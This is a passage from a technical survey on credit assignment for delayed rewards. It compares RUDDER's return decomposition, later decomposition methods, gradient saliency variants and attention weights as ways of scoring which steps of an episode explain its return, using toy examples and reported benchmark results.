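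Absolute scores are therefore suited to finding the steps that decided the outcome, and signed scores to finding the steps that helped. For a loss, one can also rank the most negative scores first. Anyone who publishes a RUDDER ranking should specify the ranking rule, because the same predictions can produce opposite lists.

A high score does not necessarily mean that the agent's action was important. If $v(s_t)$ is the expected return in state $s_t$ before the agent acts, the ideal score splits into two parts:

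$$h_t = \bigl[q(s_t, a_t) - v(s_t)\bigr] + \bigl[v(s_t) - q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the agent's choice at step $t$. The second is the effect of the environment's response to the previous action, including luck and any move by an opponent. In the toy task the second bracket is always zero, because chance enters only through the agent's own actions. In Pong, it includes the opponent's misses. Separating the two parts requires a second prediction at each step, made after the new state is known but before the action.

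Removing the LSTM's forget gate protects RUDDER against spurious scores. The RUDDER baseline of Guo and colleagues lacked this protection because it used a GRU, which can overwrite its memory at any step.

### Return decomposition after RUDDER

Later methods also turn one final return into many step rewards, but not all of them predict the return at every step. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes several. One family learns a reward for each state and action so that the rewards in an episode add up to its return. IRCR spreads the return evenly over all steps, and RRD fits the return using a random selection of steps. An even spread can help an agent learn, because good actions occur more often in good episodes, but it doesn't show which steps in a single episode decided the return.

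Lin and colleagues' method, Diaster, cuts each episode in two at a random point and trains a network to assign a value to each part so that the two values add up to the return. A step's reward is the value of the episode up to and including that step, minus the value of the episode up to the step before. A second network learns the average of these differences for each state and action. Lin and colleagues report that Diaster learned faster and reached better final performance than earlier decomposition methods on simulated robots and mazes where the agent received its reward only at the end.

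Diaster's scores are harder to interpret than RUDDER's. If we cut the toy episode after step 2, the network can assign any value $a$ to the part in which the agent gets the key and still fit every return exactly, by assigning $1 - a$ to the rest if the door opens and $-a$ if it does not. The recordings therefore do not determine the key's score. RUDDER's training at every step does determine it, because only one prediction after step 2 has the lowest expected error. Lin and colleagues show that their rewards still lead to a nearly optimal policy, but this guarantee again does not settle which steps explain the return.

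A language model that writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer presents the same problem as a chess program, because a checker can grade only the final answer. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares several attempts at the same question and gives every token in an attempt the same credit. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts RUDDER's differences in predicted return to reasoning models.

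RREDCoT uses the language model itself as the return predictor, so it needs no separate LSTM. The method cuts the reasoning into segments. After each segment, it computes the probability the model assigns to the correct answer and the probability it assigns to a reference solution that leads to that answer. A segment's score is the sum of the changes in these two probabilities. The change in the reference solution's probability is meant to credit useful steps that come long before the model is ready to answer.

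Ielanskyi and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B Instruct, for 500 steps. These are its results on five sets of mathematics problems, as the share of correct answers:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.692 | 0.429 | 0.267 | 0.906 | 0.781 |
| GRPO | 0.850 | 0.600 | 0.442 | 0.915 | 0.804 |
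| RREDCoT | 0.908 | 0.583 | 0.475 | 0.935 | 0.823 |

RREDCoT did better than GRPO on four of the five, but its training runs took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation, so running GRPO for longer might give some of the same gain. The AIME sets are also small, with 30 questions each. Over eight attempts per question, RREDCoT got four fewer answers right out of 240 than GRPO on AIME 2025, and 14 more on AIME 2024.

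The same paper compares ways of scoring the segments. Scores from gradients correlated strongly with scores from leaving out one segment at a time. RREDCoT's scores were closest to Monte Carlo estimates, which are made by having the model finish its reasoning many times from each point and counting the correct answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude that gradients and leaving out segments explain why the model wrote what it wrote, whereas RREDCoT and Monte Carlo estimates explain why it earned the reward. Gradients could still explain returns in other settings, because the gradients in this test came from a model that was generating text, and the gradient of a trained return predictor contains information about the reward.

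RREDCoT also depends on the reference solution. If the model is working toward the right answer by a different method, a good step may lower the probability of the reference and so get a bad score.

In October 2026 two papers proposed methods that don't learn a return predictor. One of them, *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026), tests statistically which parts of the state change more often after one action than after another. The method marks the decisions that control those parts and records the average return that follows each choice.

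Selvakumar compared the new method with RUDDER on a version of the watch-repair problem, using 20 random seeds for each. The new method needed an average of 1,532 episodes to reach 95% correct decisions, while RUDDER needed 3,327. The difference is statistically significant. But the task suits the new method very well, because the state has five separate parts, there are two actions, and only the first of about 50 decisions matters. The RUDDER results also come from Selvakumar's own implementation.

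The method's name refers partly to a second version, for language model agents, that works by retrieval. Since the statistical test is impractical on free text, this version marks every turn in which the agent changes something through a tool. It then gives extra credit to the marked turns whose output most resembles the end of the episode. Selvakumar tested it on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, against LOOP, a training method that credits all tokens equally. At the last training step, the retrieval version succeeded in 22 of 48 attempts (45.8%) and LOOP in 17 of 48 (35.4%), with one training run each. Selvakumar presents this as a demonstration, not confirmation. Nobody has compared the retrieval version with RUDDER.

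*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) reverses the usual order and uses an explanation to produce the step rewards. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the finished episode, names the earlier events that led to each outcome, and gives each event a weight. A fixed procedure then moves the reward to those events without changing the total, and can repeat the process to move the reward to the causes of those events.

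Corcoll and colleagues tested their method in Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools, and gave the whole reward at the end of the episode. The method beat both PPO and LaRe, an earlier method that also uses a language model to construct rewards, at all four episode lengths. With episodes of up to 1,000 steps, its return was about twice that of LaRe. In WordCraft, a game of combining items according to recipes, all the methods solved the easy version. On the hard version, Corcoll and colleagues' method did nearly as well as a variant given the true recipes, while PPO and LaRe learned little. Neither comparison included RUDDER.

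These games are easier for a language model because it has already learned that keys open doors and that pickaxes come before stone. An environment with unfamiliar rules would be a harder test. The scores also depend on how many times the procedure repeats. Suppose the model names the door as the only cause of success in the toy episode, and the key as the only cause of the door opening. The first round gives the door the full reward of 1 and the key nothing, and the second round moves all of it to the key.

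## Saliency and the gradients of the predicted return

RUDDER needs a network that predicts the return at every step, but gradient saliency also works with a network that predicts it only once, after the last step. Saliency treats the finished episode as a list of numbers and computes how a small change in each number would change the prediction.

### The plain gradient

Let $F(X)$ be the predicted return of an episode $X$, and let $x_{t,i}$ be the $i$-th number in the input at step $t$, such as the speed of a robot's knee. The plain or "vanilla" gradient scores this number with the partial derivative

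$$g_{t,i} = \frac{\partial F(X)}{\partial x_{t,i}}.$$

If the derivative of the predicted return with respect to one input number is 2, raising that number by 0.01 and leaving the other inputs unchanged raises the predicted return by about 0.02. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all the input numbers at all the steps, so the method takes little compute.

The key-and-door predictor is K × D, where K is 1 if the agent picks up the key and D is 1 if the door opens. Its derivative is D with respect to K and K with respect to D. In the successful episode both are 1, so the key and the door each score 1 and the three walking steps score 0.

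In an episode without the key, K and D are both 0, and so are both derivatives, because success needs two changes and a derivative measures the effect of only one at a time. Five out of six of the toy agent's losses happen this way, and the gradient doesn't identify the missing actions in any of them. In the remaining losses, the agent has the key but fails at the door. The gradient is then 0 for the key and 1 for the door, which correctly identifies the missing action.

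A derivative can also be close to zero because the prediction has levelled off, which is one of RUDDER's arguments against sensitivity analysis. A win-or-loss predictor is flattest when its predicted probability of winning is near 0 or 1, so its gradients can be smallest in the episodes it predicts best.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get around the flat regions by choosing a baseline input $X'$, which stands for the absence of information, and averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

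$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,i} = (x_{t,i} - x'_{t,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(X' + \alpha (X - X')\bigr)}{\partial x_{t,i}}\, d\alpha.$$

With an all-zero baseline, the line for the successful episode runs from K = D = 0 to K = D = 1. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, both inputs and both derivatives equal $\alpha$. The average of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is 0.5, so the key and the door each score 0.5.

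These scores add up to 1, the difference between the predictions for the episode and the baseline. The scores always add up to this difference, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness makes the size and sign of a score meaningful. A score of 0.5 is half of the predicted win, whereas a plain gradient of 1 is only a rate of change.

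If the predictor uses only the door, both methods give the key a score of 0 and the door a score of 1. More generally, for the perfect predictors $f_c$ described earlier, the key's gradient is $1 - c$ and its integrated gradient is $(1-c)/2$, so both scores depend on $c$, which the recordings don't determine.

In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues use 20 to 300 gradient computations per explanation. If the scores do not add up to the difference in predictions, as completeness requires, one needs more points.

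The scores depend on the path, and the straight line is only one choice. If the key is switched on first and the door second, the prediction stays at 0 until the door opens, so the door gets 1 and the key gets 0. In the opposite order, the key gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs that play the same role in the function and have the same values. Other researchers have derived the same method from other axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each of these results fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance. The steps in a game have an order, so it is not obvious that a key at step 2 and a door at step 4 should count as interchangeable.

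### Averages over noise and over baselines

Gradients can change sharply between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad computes the gradient for $N$ noisy copies of the input and takes the mean:

$$\mathrm{SG}_{t,i} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} g_{t,i}(X + \varepsilon_n),$$

where each $\varepsilon_n$ is random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The paper that introduced it, *SmoothGrad* (2017), reports that the same averaging also makes maps from integrated gradients more coherent, and that adding noise while training the network sharpens them further.

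VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but takes the variance of the gradients instead of their mean:

$$\mathrm{VG}_{t,i} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl(g_{t,i}(X + \varepsilon_n) - \mathrm{SG}_{t,i}\bigr)^2.$$

The two formulas measure different things, although they look similar. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) shows that VarGrad depends only on higher derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes, and not on the gradient itself. For the toy predictor K × D, the key's gradient is D plus noise, and its variance is $\sigma^2$ whether or not the door opened. VarGrad therefore gives the key and the door the same score in every episode. For the toy predictor that uses only the door, the gradient never changes, so VarGrad gives the door a score of 0 even though the prediction depends entirely on the door.

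Two other variants change the baseline. A uniform baseline gives each feature a random value from its allowed range, independently of the others. A single draw can produce very unequal attributions. For example, with baseline values of 0.9 for the key and 0.2 for the door, integrated gradients give the key 0.06 and the door 0.76. Averaged over many draws, each gets 0.375.

Expected gradients average over baselines as well, but usually draw them from the training data, so each baseline is a complete recorded episode:

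$$\mathrm{EG}_{t,i} = \mathrm{E}_{X',\,\alpha}\!\left[(x_{t,i} - x'_{t,i})\, \frac{\partial F\bigl(X' + \alpha (X - X')\bigr)}{\partial x_{t,i}}\right],$$

with $\alpha$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A uniform baseline can contain nine tenths of a key, while a recorded episode contains only combinations that occurred together. The next table applies the methods to the predictor K × D and adds RUDDER's ideal scores for comparison. Each cell gives the key's score and then the door's.

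| Episode | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Expected gradients | RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the key, opens the door | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.35 | 0.4, 0.2 |
| Gets the key, fails to open the door | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, −0.4 | 0.4, −0.8 |
| Does not get the key | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −0.2, −0.2 | −0.4, 0 |

Expected gradients and RUDDER have the same total in each row because both measure the episode against the agent's average return of 0.4, but they rank the key and the door in opposite orders in the successful episode. RUDDER reveals the steps in the order they happened, so the door gets credit only for what was still uncertain after the key. Expected gradients compare the finished episode with other finished episodes, some of which have the key but not the door.

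### When a blank state cannot exist

Integrated gradients from a zero baseline assign no credit in either kind of lost episode in the table, because the prediction is 0 for both the episode and the baseline, so there is no difference to divide. A won episode is a better baseline for explaining a loss. With that baseline, the door gets −1 when the agent has the key but fails to open the door, and the key and the door get −0.5 each when the agent never gets the key.

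Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose prediction is close to zero, such as a black image. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee examine this advice in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020). The formula multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so a feature that equals its baseline value always scores 0. With a black baseline, black pixels score 0 even if they make up the object in the picture. Their second example is a hypothetical patient with a blood sugar level of zero, which is fatal but would get no importance with an all-zero baseline.

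Games have the same problem. A CartPole state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, so four zeros describe a motionless cart with a perfectly upright pole, which is the best state in the game. In Pendulum, an all-zero state cannot exist, because two of the three numbers are the cosine and sine of an angle, and their squares always add up to 1. A black Pong screen has no ball and no paddles. If the researcher padded short episodes with zeros, the network has seen all-zero steps, but only as a sign that an episode was short.

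Using another recorded episode as the baseline ensures that the starting point is possible, but the inputs interpolated between the two episodes can still be impossible. For example, the midpoint between two Pong frames shows two faint balls. Sturmfels and colleagues concede that such blends fall outside the training data, so the network's response to them may not reflect anything it learned from real episodes.

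### Discrete actions

The predicted return has no derivative with respect to an action such as "up", because actions are discrete. However, the network first turns each action into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and one can take the gradient with respect to this vector. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros as the baseline. In a game, the zero vector doesn't represent any action, not even standing still, so the learned embedding for "do nothing" is a more natural choice if the game has that action.

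Even when the predictor is differentiable, its values at discrete inputs don't determine its gradient. Suppose we replace K and D in the predictor with $s(K)$ and $s(D)$, where $s(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$. Since $s(0) = 0$ and $s(1) = 1$, every prediction for a real episode stays the same. But the slope of $s$ is zero at both points, so both plain gradients in the successful episode fall from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients still give 0.5 to each input, because they accumulate the gradient along the whole path from 0 to 1.

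A direct substitute is to swap in each of the other actions, one time step at a time, and run the predictor again. Pong has six actions, so a 200-step episode needs 1,000 extra predictions, which a small network can do quickly. This measures how the predictor responds to a real alternative action but, as with any edited recording, doesn't show how the game would have continued.

### From many features to one score per step

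A step in You-Shall-Not-Pass has 397 numbers, and each has its own gradient. To rank the steps, one has to combine them.

With integrated gradients, the natural choice is to add the signed feature scores within each time step. The step scores then add up to the difference in predictions, just as the feature scores did. However, opposing contributions within a step cancel. If the ball's position contributes +0.6 and the paddle's position −0.6, the step's score is 0, the same as for a step where nothing happened.

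Adding absolute values gives that step 1.2, so it stands out. But the sum no longer shows whether the step helped or hurt, the scores no longer add up to a fixed total, and small errors accumulate instead of partly canceling. A Pong frame has 6,400 pixels. If each has an error of 0.001 with a random sign, the signed errors typically add up to about 0.08, and the absolute errors to 6.4. A frame with 10% more noise would then gain 0.64, which is more than a real contribution of 0.5 elsewhere. A compromise is to add the signed scores within a step and take the absolute value of the result, as Sturmfels and colleagues do with the color channels of a pixel. This limits the noise, but positive and negative contributions within a step still cancel.

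A signed sum of plain gradients makes little sense because it gives the effect of raising every number in the step by one unit, whether that unit is a meter, a radian or a brightness level. Multiplying each gradient by the typical variation of its feature at least puts them on one scale. Guo and colleagues do not say how they combined their saliency scores, although the method can change which steps rank highest.

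### Why early steps fade

In a recurrent network, an early input can affect the prediction only through the memory, which the network updates at every later step. The chain rule turns this into a long product:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_T} \cdot \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t} \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

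If each factor shrinks the signal to 95% of its size, an input 100 steps before the end keeps 0.6% of its gradient, and at 99% it keeps 37%. A ranking by gradient can therefore favor late steps because they are late.

An LSTM's gates help it learn over long sequences, but Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) argue in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* that the gates do not do enough to preserve saliency at early time steps. In their derivation, the saliency of early steps depends mainly on the forget gate, and it shrinks as gate values below 1 are multiplied together over time. RUDDER's LSTM avoids this particular loss because it has no forget gate.

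Their remedy changes what the network receives. At step $t$, an ordinary cell gets only the current input. With input-cell attention it gets a mixture of all the inputs so far. Let $X_t$ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs $x_1$ to $x_t$. The network computes

$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^\top)\bigr), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned, and the softmax makes the weights in each row of $A_t$ positive and equal to 1 in total. Each row of $M_t$ is a weighted average of the inputs, and different rows can concentrate on different steps. The LSTM cell takes $M_t$ in place of $x_t$. In the toy episode, the cell at step 5 could take half of its input from step 2 and half from step 4. The gradient then gets from the prediction to the key in one jump instead of passing through three memory updates.

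Ismail and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 steps and 100 features of random noise. In a block of steps and features, they added 1 for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so they knew where the signal was. They trained networks to tell the classes apart and scored how much the saliency maps overlapped with the data, from 0 to 1, using weighted Jaccard similarity.

| Position of the signal | LSTM: accuracy | LSTM: overlap | With input-cell attention: accuracy | With input-cell attention: overlap |
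|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Steps 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Steps 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |
| Different in each example | 49.1% | 0.000 | 77.6% | 0.104 |

In the first and last rows the plain LSTM did no better than chance, so its saliency maps could not show which steps mattered. The evidence against saliency comes from the second row, where the LSTM was right 98.6% of the time and must have used the middle steps, but its saliency map did not show them. Input-cell attention did better in every row, though an overlap of about 0.1 is still far from 1.

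The last row most closely resembles a game, because the decisive moment moves from episode to episode. Input-cell attention had its lowest accuracy there, while an LSTM with ordinary attention over its memories reached 100% on the same data, with an overlap of 0.060. Guo and colleagues' saliency baseline also used input-cell attention, and it produced the Pong predictor that could not recognize a loss. That failure may be due more to the network than to the gradients, but nobody has tested this by applying the same saliency methods to a different network.

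A more convincing experiment used brain scans. The networks had to identify which task a person was performing from a recording of the task followed by a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so an accurate explanation should highlight the task period. Yet more than 70% of the plain LSTM's most salient features (the top 10%) came from the rest period. Removing them lowered its accuracy by 2%, while removing the features that were most salient for the other network lowered it by 6%. The plain LSTM was therefore using early information that its gradients did not show. Saliency would be prone to the same error in an episode where the decisive action comes early and the agent's later actions matter little.

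### Finding the right step but not the right feature

In their next paper, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail and colleagues built 70 artificial datasets and compared gradient and other methods on LSTMs, LSTMs with input-cell attention, convolutional networks for sequences, and transformers. They reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy.

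Across these networks, the methods generally found the informative time steps but marked nearly all the features within them as important. This matters little here, because a step's score sums over its features. More worryingly, when the researchers removed the features that a method ranked highest for LSTMs, accuracy fell about as much as when they removed features at random, whichever method they used. The choice of network affected explanation quality more than the choice of saliency method did.

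The same paper proposes a correction called temporal saliency rescaling. It blanks out one step at a time, recomputes the saliency map for the whole sequence, and scores the step by the total change in the map. It then does the same for single features within the important steps and multiplies the two scores. On one dataset with a moving signal, this raised the plain gradient's combined precision and recall from 0.225 to 0.335 on a convolutional network. Ranking the steps of an episode would need only the first part, but that still takes 201 saliency maps for a 200-step episode. The step score also measures the change in the explanation rather than the change in the prediction.

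### Checking that a map depends on the network

A saliency map can look sensible because it traces the outlines in a picture, whatever the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One replaces the trained weights with random ones, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. Guo and colleagues say they chose their saliency methods because these pass the tests.

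Sturmfels and colleagues showed that failing the first test does not prove a method wrong. They modified handwritten digits so that the brightness of randomly scattered noise revealed the digit. Expected gradients then produced similar maps for an untrained network and for one with over 99% accuracy, even though the accurate network did need the noise. In another example, the brightness of one corner revealed the digit. A simple edge detector produced a better-looking map, but expected gradients correctly showed that the network relied on the corner.

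Passing the checks shows only that a method responds to the weights, not that it ranks the inputs correctly, and a method that passes on images may behave differently on a recurrent network. Someone with a return predictor can run the checks on it by comparing its step scores with those of an untrained copy and of a copy trained on shuffled returns. The untrained copy is especially useful because its gradients probably fade too. If all the importance falls on the last 20 steps in both the trained and untrained networks, the architecture may explain the ranking.

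### Testing saliency maps of single actions in the game

Greydanus and colleagues made saliency maps of single actions by blurring small patches of an Atari frame and measuring how much the agent's output changed. Non-experts reasoned better about the agents after seeing the maps. But the maps only show which parts of the frame the output is sensitive to, so viewers have to infer why.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) tested such interpretations in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* by changing the game. In Breakout, high saliency around a tunnel through the bricks had suggested that agents learn to aim for tunnels. If so, the saliency should move with the tunnel. When they mirrored the wall, the saliency pattern was not mirrored with it, so it depended at least partly on location. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. They also reviewed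 earlier work and found experimental support for only 7% of the claims that researchers had drawn from saliency maps, according to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025).

Beylier and colleagues try to make the maps more reliable. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in an object, such as a paddle, and average the result over a fixed set of 50 inputs. Since the inputs stay the same during training, any change in the averages must come from the network's weights and not from the edges or colors in the pictures. They repeat the main results with several saliency methods and then test the agents' behavior, for example by recoloring the bricks in Breakout. A return predictor's step scores could go through the same procedure, with events such as "the agent hits the ball" in place of objects.

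### Six variants on return predictors

Guo and colleagues compared six gradient methods on their return predictors: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, expected gradients, and integrated gradients with an ordinary and with a uniform baseline. They kept the 10, 20 or 30 highest-scoring steps of an episode, set the rest to zero, and measured how well the predictor still predicted the true outcome. In CartPole and Pendulum, they instead measured how close the new prediction was to the original. Integrated gradients did best overall in the three games with delayed rewards, apart from the near-tie under Pong's biased predictor, and in the two control tasks.

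This ranking does not match results elsewhere. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) removed the highest-ranked pixels from images and retrained the network each time. Plain and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking, while VarGrad did far better. The time-series benchmark found no clear winner.

The test in Guo and colleagues' comparison may have favored integrated gradients. It removed steps by replacing them with zeros, and researchers usually use zeros as the baseline for integrated gradients. If Guo and colleagues did too, the method measured each step against the same values that the test substituted for it. Sturmfels and colleagues raise this issue for images, asking whether a uniform baseline would do better if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise. Running the comparison with several kinds of replacement would show whether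 the zeros gave integrated gradients an advantage.

Guo and colleagues also added small random noise to the input and measured how much each explanation changed, where 0 is the best score. All six methods scored 0 on Pong, but a predictor that always outputs a win would produce the same result. This bias may not fully explain the scores, since RUDDER also scored 0 on Pong with an accurate predictor. Still, stability alone is not evidence that an explanation is right.

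Guo and colleagues compared only the best saliency variant with the other baselines. The main paper says they chose it by its fidelity to the agent, but the supplement says they chose it by how well it explained the predictor. These two measures sometimes disagree, so if they used the predictor measure, one of the other five variants might have found steps that mattered more to the agent.

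## Recurrent networks with attention

A recurrent network with attention computes a weight for every time step when it predicts a return. People often read these weights as the importance of each step, so explaining a prediction takes no separate calculation, unlike with gradient saliency.

### From translation to step scores

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention for translation. Earlier translation networks compressed a whole sentence into one vector of fixed length, and their translations got much worse as sentences got longer. The new network keeps its internal state from every word of the sentence and takes a weighted average of these states for each new word of the translation. This raised the score on an English-to-French test from 17.8 to 26.8 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations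 that runs from 0 to 100. The best version's translations did not get worse even on sentences of 50 words or more.

A recurrent network without attention predicts the return from its final memory state alone, so that state must hold everything the prediction needs from the episode. With attention, the network can use its memory states from every step.

The recurrent network first produces the memories $h_1, \dots, h_T$ as before. A small scoring layer then turns each memory into one number,

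$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W h_t + b),$$

where tanh squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\exp(e_1) + \dots + \exp(e_T)}.$$

The network averages the memories with these weights and predicts the return from the result:

$$c = \alpha_1 h_1 + \dots + \alpha_T h_T, \qquad \hat{y} = \theta^\top c + b_0.$$

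If the return is a win or a loss, a final function converts this output into a probability. Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $v$, $\theta$, $b_0$ and the recurrent network together, using only the error in the predicted return.

Bahdanau and colleagues' translator computes new weights for each word it outputs. A return predictor has only one output, so it computes one set of weights per episode, and $\alpha_t$ serves as the importance of step $t$. If the scores in the key-and-door episode were 0, 2, 0, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.08, 0.56, 0.08, 0.21 and 0.08, with the largest two on the key and the door.

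Guo and colleagues used tanh attention for their baseline. They started from the code that Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) released with *Attention is not not Explanation*, a paper about whether attention weights can serve as explanations.

In translation, anyone who knows both languages can check the attention weights. For the phrase "European Economic Area", the network correctly matched "zone" with "Area", although French puts the words in a different order. There is no comparable reference for checking which time steps a return should be matched to.

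### What a weight leaves out

Attention weights are never negative, so they do not show whether a step helped or hurt. Opening the door in a won episode and failing to open it in a lost one could both get a weight of 0.9.

The weights are also relative, since they sum to 1 in every episode, even one where nothing the agent did affected the return. They are hard to compare between episodes of different lengths, because a weight of 0.1 is half the average in a five-step episode but 20 times the average in a 200-step episode.

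Some of the missing information is elsewhere in the network. With the linear output above, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\,(\theta^\top h_t),$$

so the memory from step $t$ adds exactly $\alpha_t\,\theta^\top h_t$, which can be positive or negative. A memory with a weight of 0.6 adds nothing if $\theta^\top h_t = 0$, while one with a weight of 0.1 adds 0.5 if $\theta^\top h_t = 5$. For a win or a loss, the same sum applies before the conversion to a probability. This product describes the prediction better than the weight alone does, but it still gives the credit to a memory and not to an action.

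### The memory at step 5 already contains the key and the door

The main weakness of attention as a step score is that a recurrent memory carries information forward from earlier steps. Suppose the memory in the toy task holds three numbers, which indicate whether the agent has the key, whether the door is open, and whether the episode is ending. After step 5 of the successful episode, all three are 1. The next table shows three possible networks whose scoring layers give a memory a high score for different reasons. The weights are rounded, because a softmax never gives exactly 0.

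| What raises the score | Step 1 | Step 2 (key) | Step 3 | Step 4 (door) | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The episode is ending | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The door is open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The agent has the key | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weighted average of the "door open" number is 1, 1 and 0.5 in the three networks and 0 in every failed episode, so all three can predict every return correctly. The first puts all its weight on a step where the agent does nothing, so its weights don't identify the key or the door. The third gives picking up the key the same weight as walking away with it.

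A network whose memory marked only new events could give 0.5 each to the key and the door. But the error in the final prediction is already zero for the other three networks, so minimizing that error does not favor this one.

The problem grows with the length of the episode. If the outcome is settled at step 50 of 200, the memory at any of the 151 steps from 50 to 200 can contain it, and the attention weight can be on any of them. Many text models use a bidirectional network, which also processes the sequence backward, so even the memory at step 1 can contain the outcome. Removing the recurrent network does not solve the problem in a game, because the state at step 5 itself shows that the agent has the key and that the door is open.

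Attention in forecasting models often concentrates on the latest step. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) describes a transformer that predicts how nuclear accidents develop. In the scenario it predicted best, the most recent position had the highest attention weight at 94.3% of the steps examined. This may be reasonable for a forecast, since a reactor's current state is probably the best guide to its next one. In a return predictor, the same pattern would assign the credit to the end of the episode.

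### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have debated attention weights mostly in work on text, where a document's words correspond to time steps and its label, such as "positive review", corresponds to the return.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained bidirectional LSTMs with attention on text classification, question answering and logical inference. They compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by the effect of leaving out each word, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On movie reviews, the average correlation between the attention and gradient rankings was 0.37. Replacing the LSTM with a simple network that processed each word separately raised the correlation to about 0.65. On messages from two newsgroups, the same change raised it from about 0.1 to 0.65.

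Gradients are also imperfect, and Jain and Wallace do not treat them as ground truth. The difference between the two kinds of network is more informative, because it suggests that the recurrent memory causes the problem by mixing information from many words before attention weights it, as in the toy example.

In their second experiment, they kept the trained network and its memories but changed the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights at random, 100 times for each document, and often found little change in the prediction. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 in classification tasks. In one negative movie review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". The alternative weights highlighted "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. For many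 documents in most of the datasets, they found alternative weights that hardly overlapped with the originals.

The main exception was predicting from hospital notes whether a patient had diabetes. Changing the weights did change the prediction for patients who had it. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these notes reveal the diagnosis, so the network has to give weight to those words. By analogy, attention might work best for episodes where the evidence is visible only briefly, but in most games it stays visible, in the state or in the memory.

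In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether the attention weights rank the memories correctly, ignoring how the memories relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted category changed, using four datasets with five or ten categories each.

In one set of models, the final attention layer assigned a weight to each sentence of a document. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of the documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith partly attribute this to repetition, since several sentences may each be enough to identify a topic.

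They then removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually needed fewer than a random order, but often more than ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. For every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did.

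The number of removals also depended on how far the network mixed information. In models with recurrent networks, the decision often did not change until most of the items were gone. It changed much sooner in models that mixed each word only with its close neighbors, and sooner still in models with no mixing. In the models with no mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. It did worst in the recurrent models, and a recurrent return predictor is a model of this kind.

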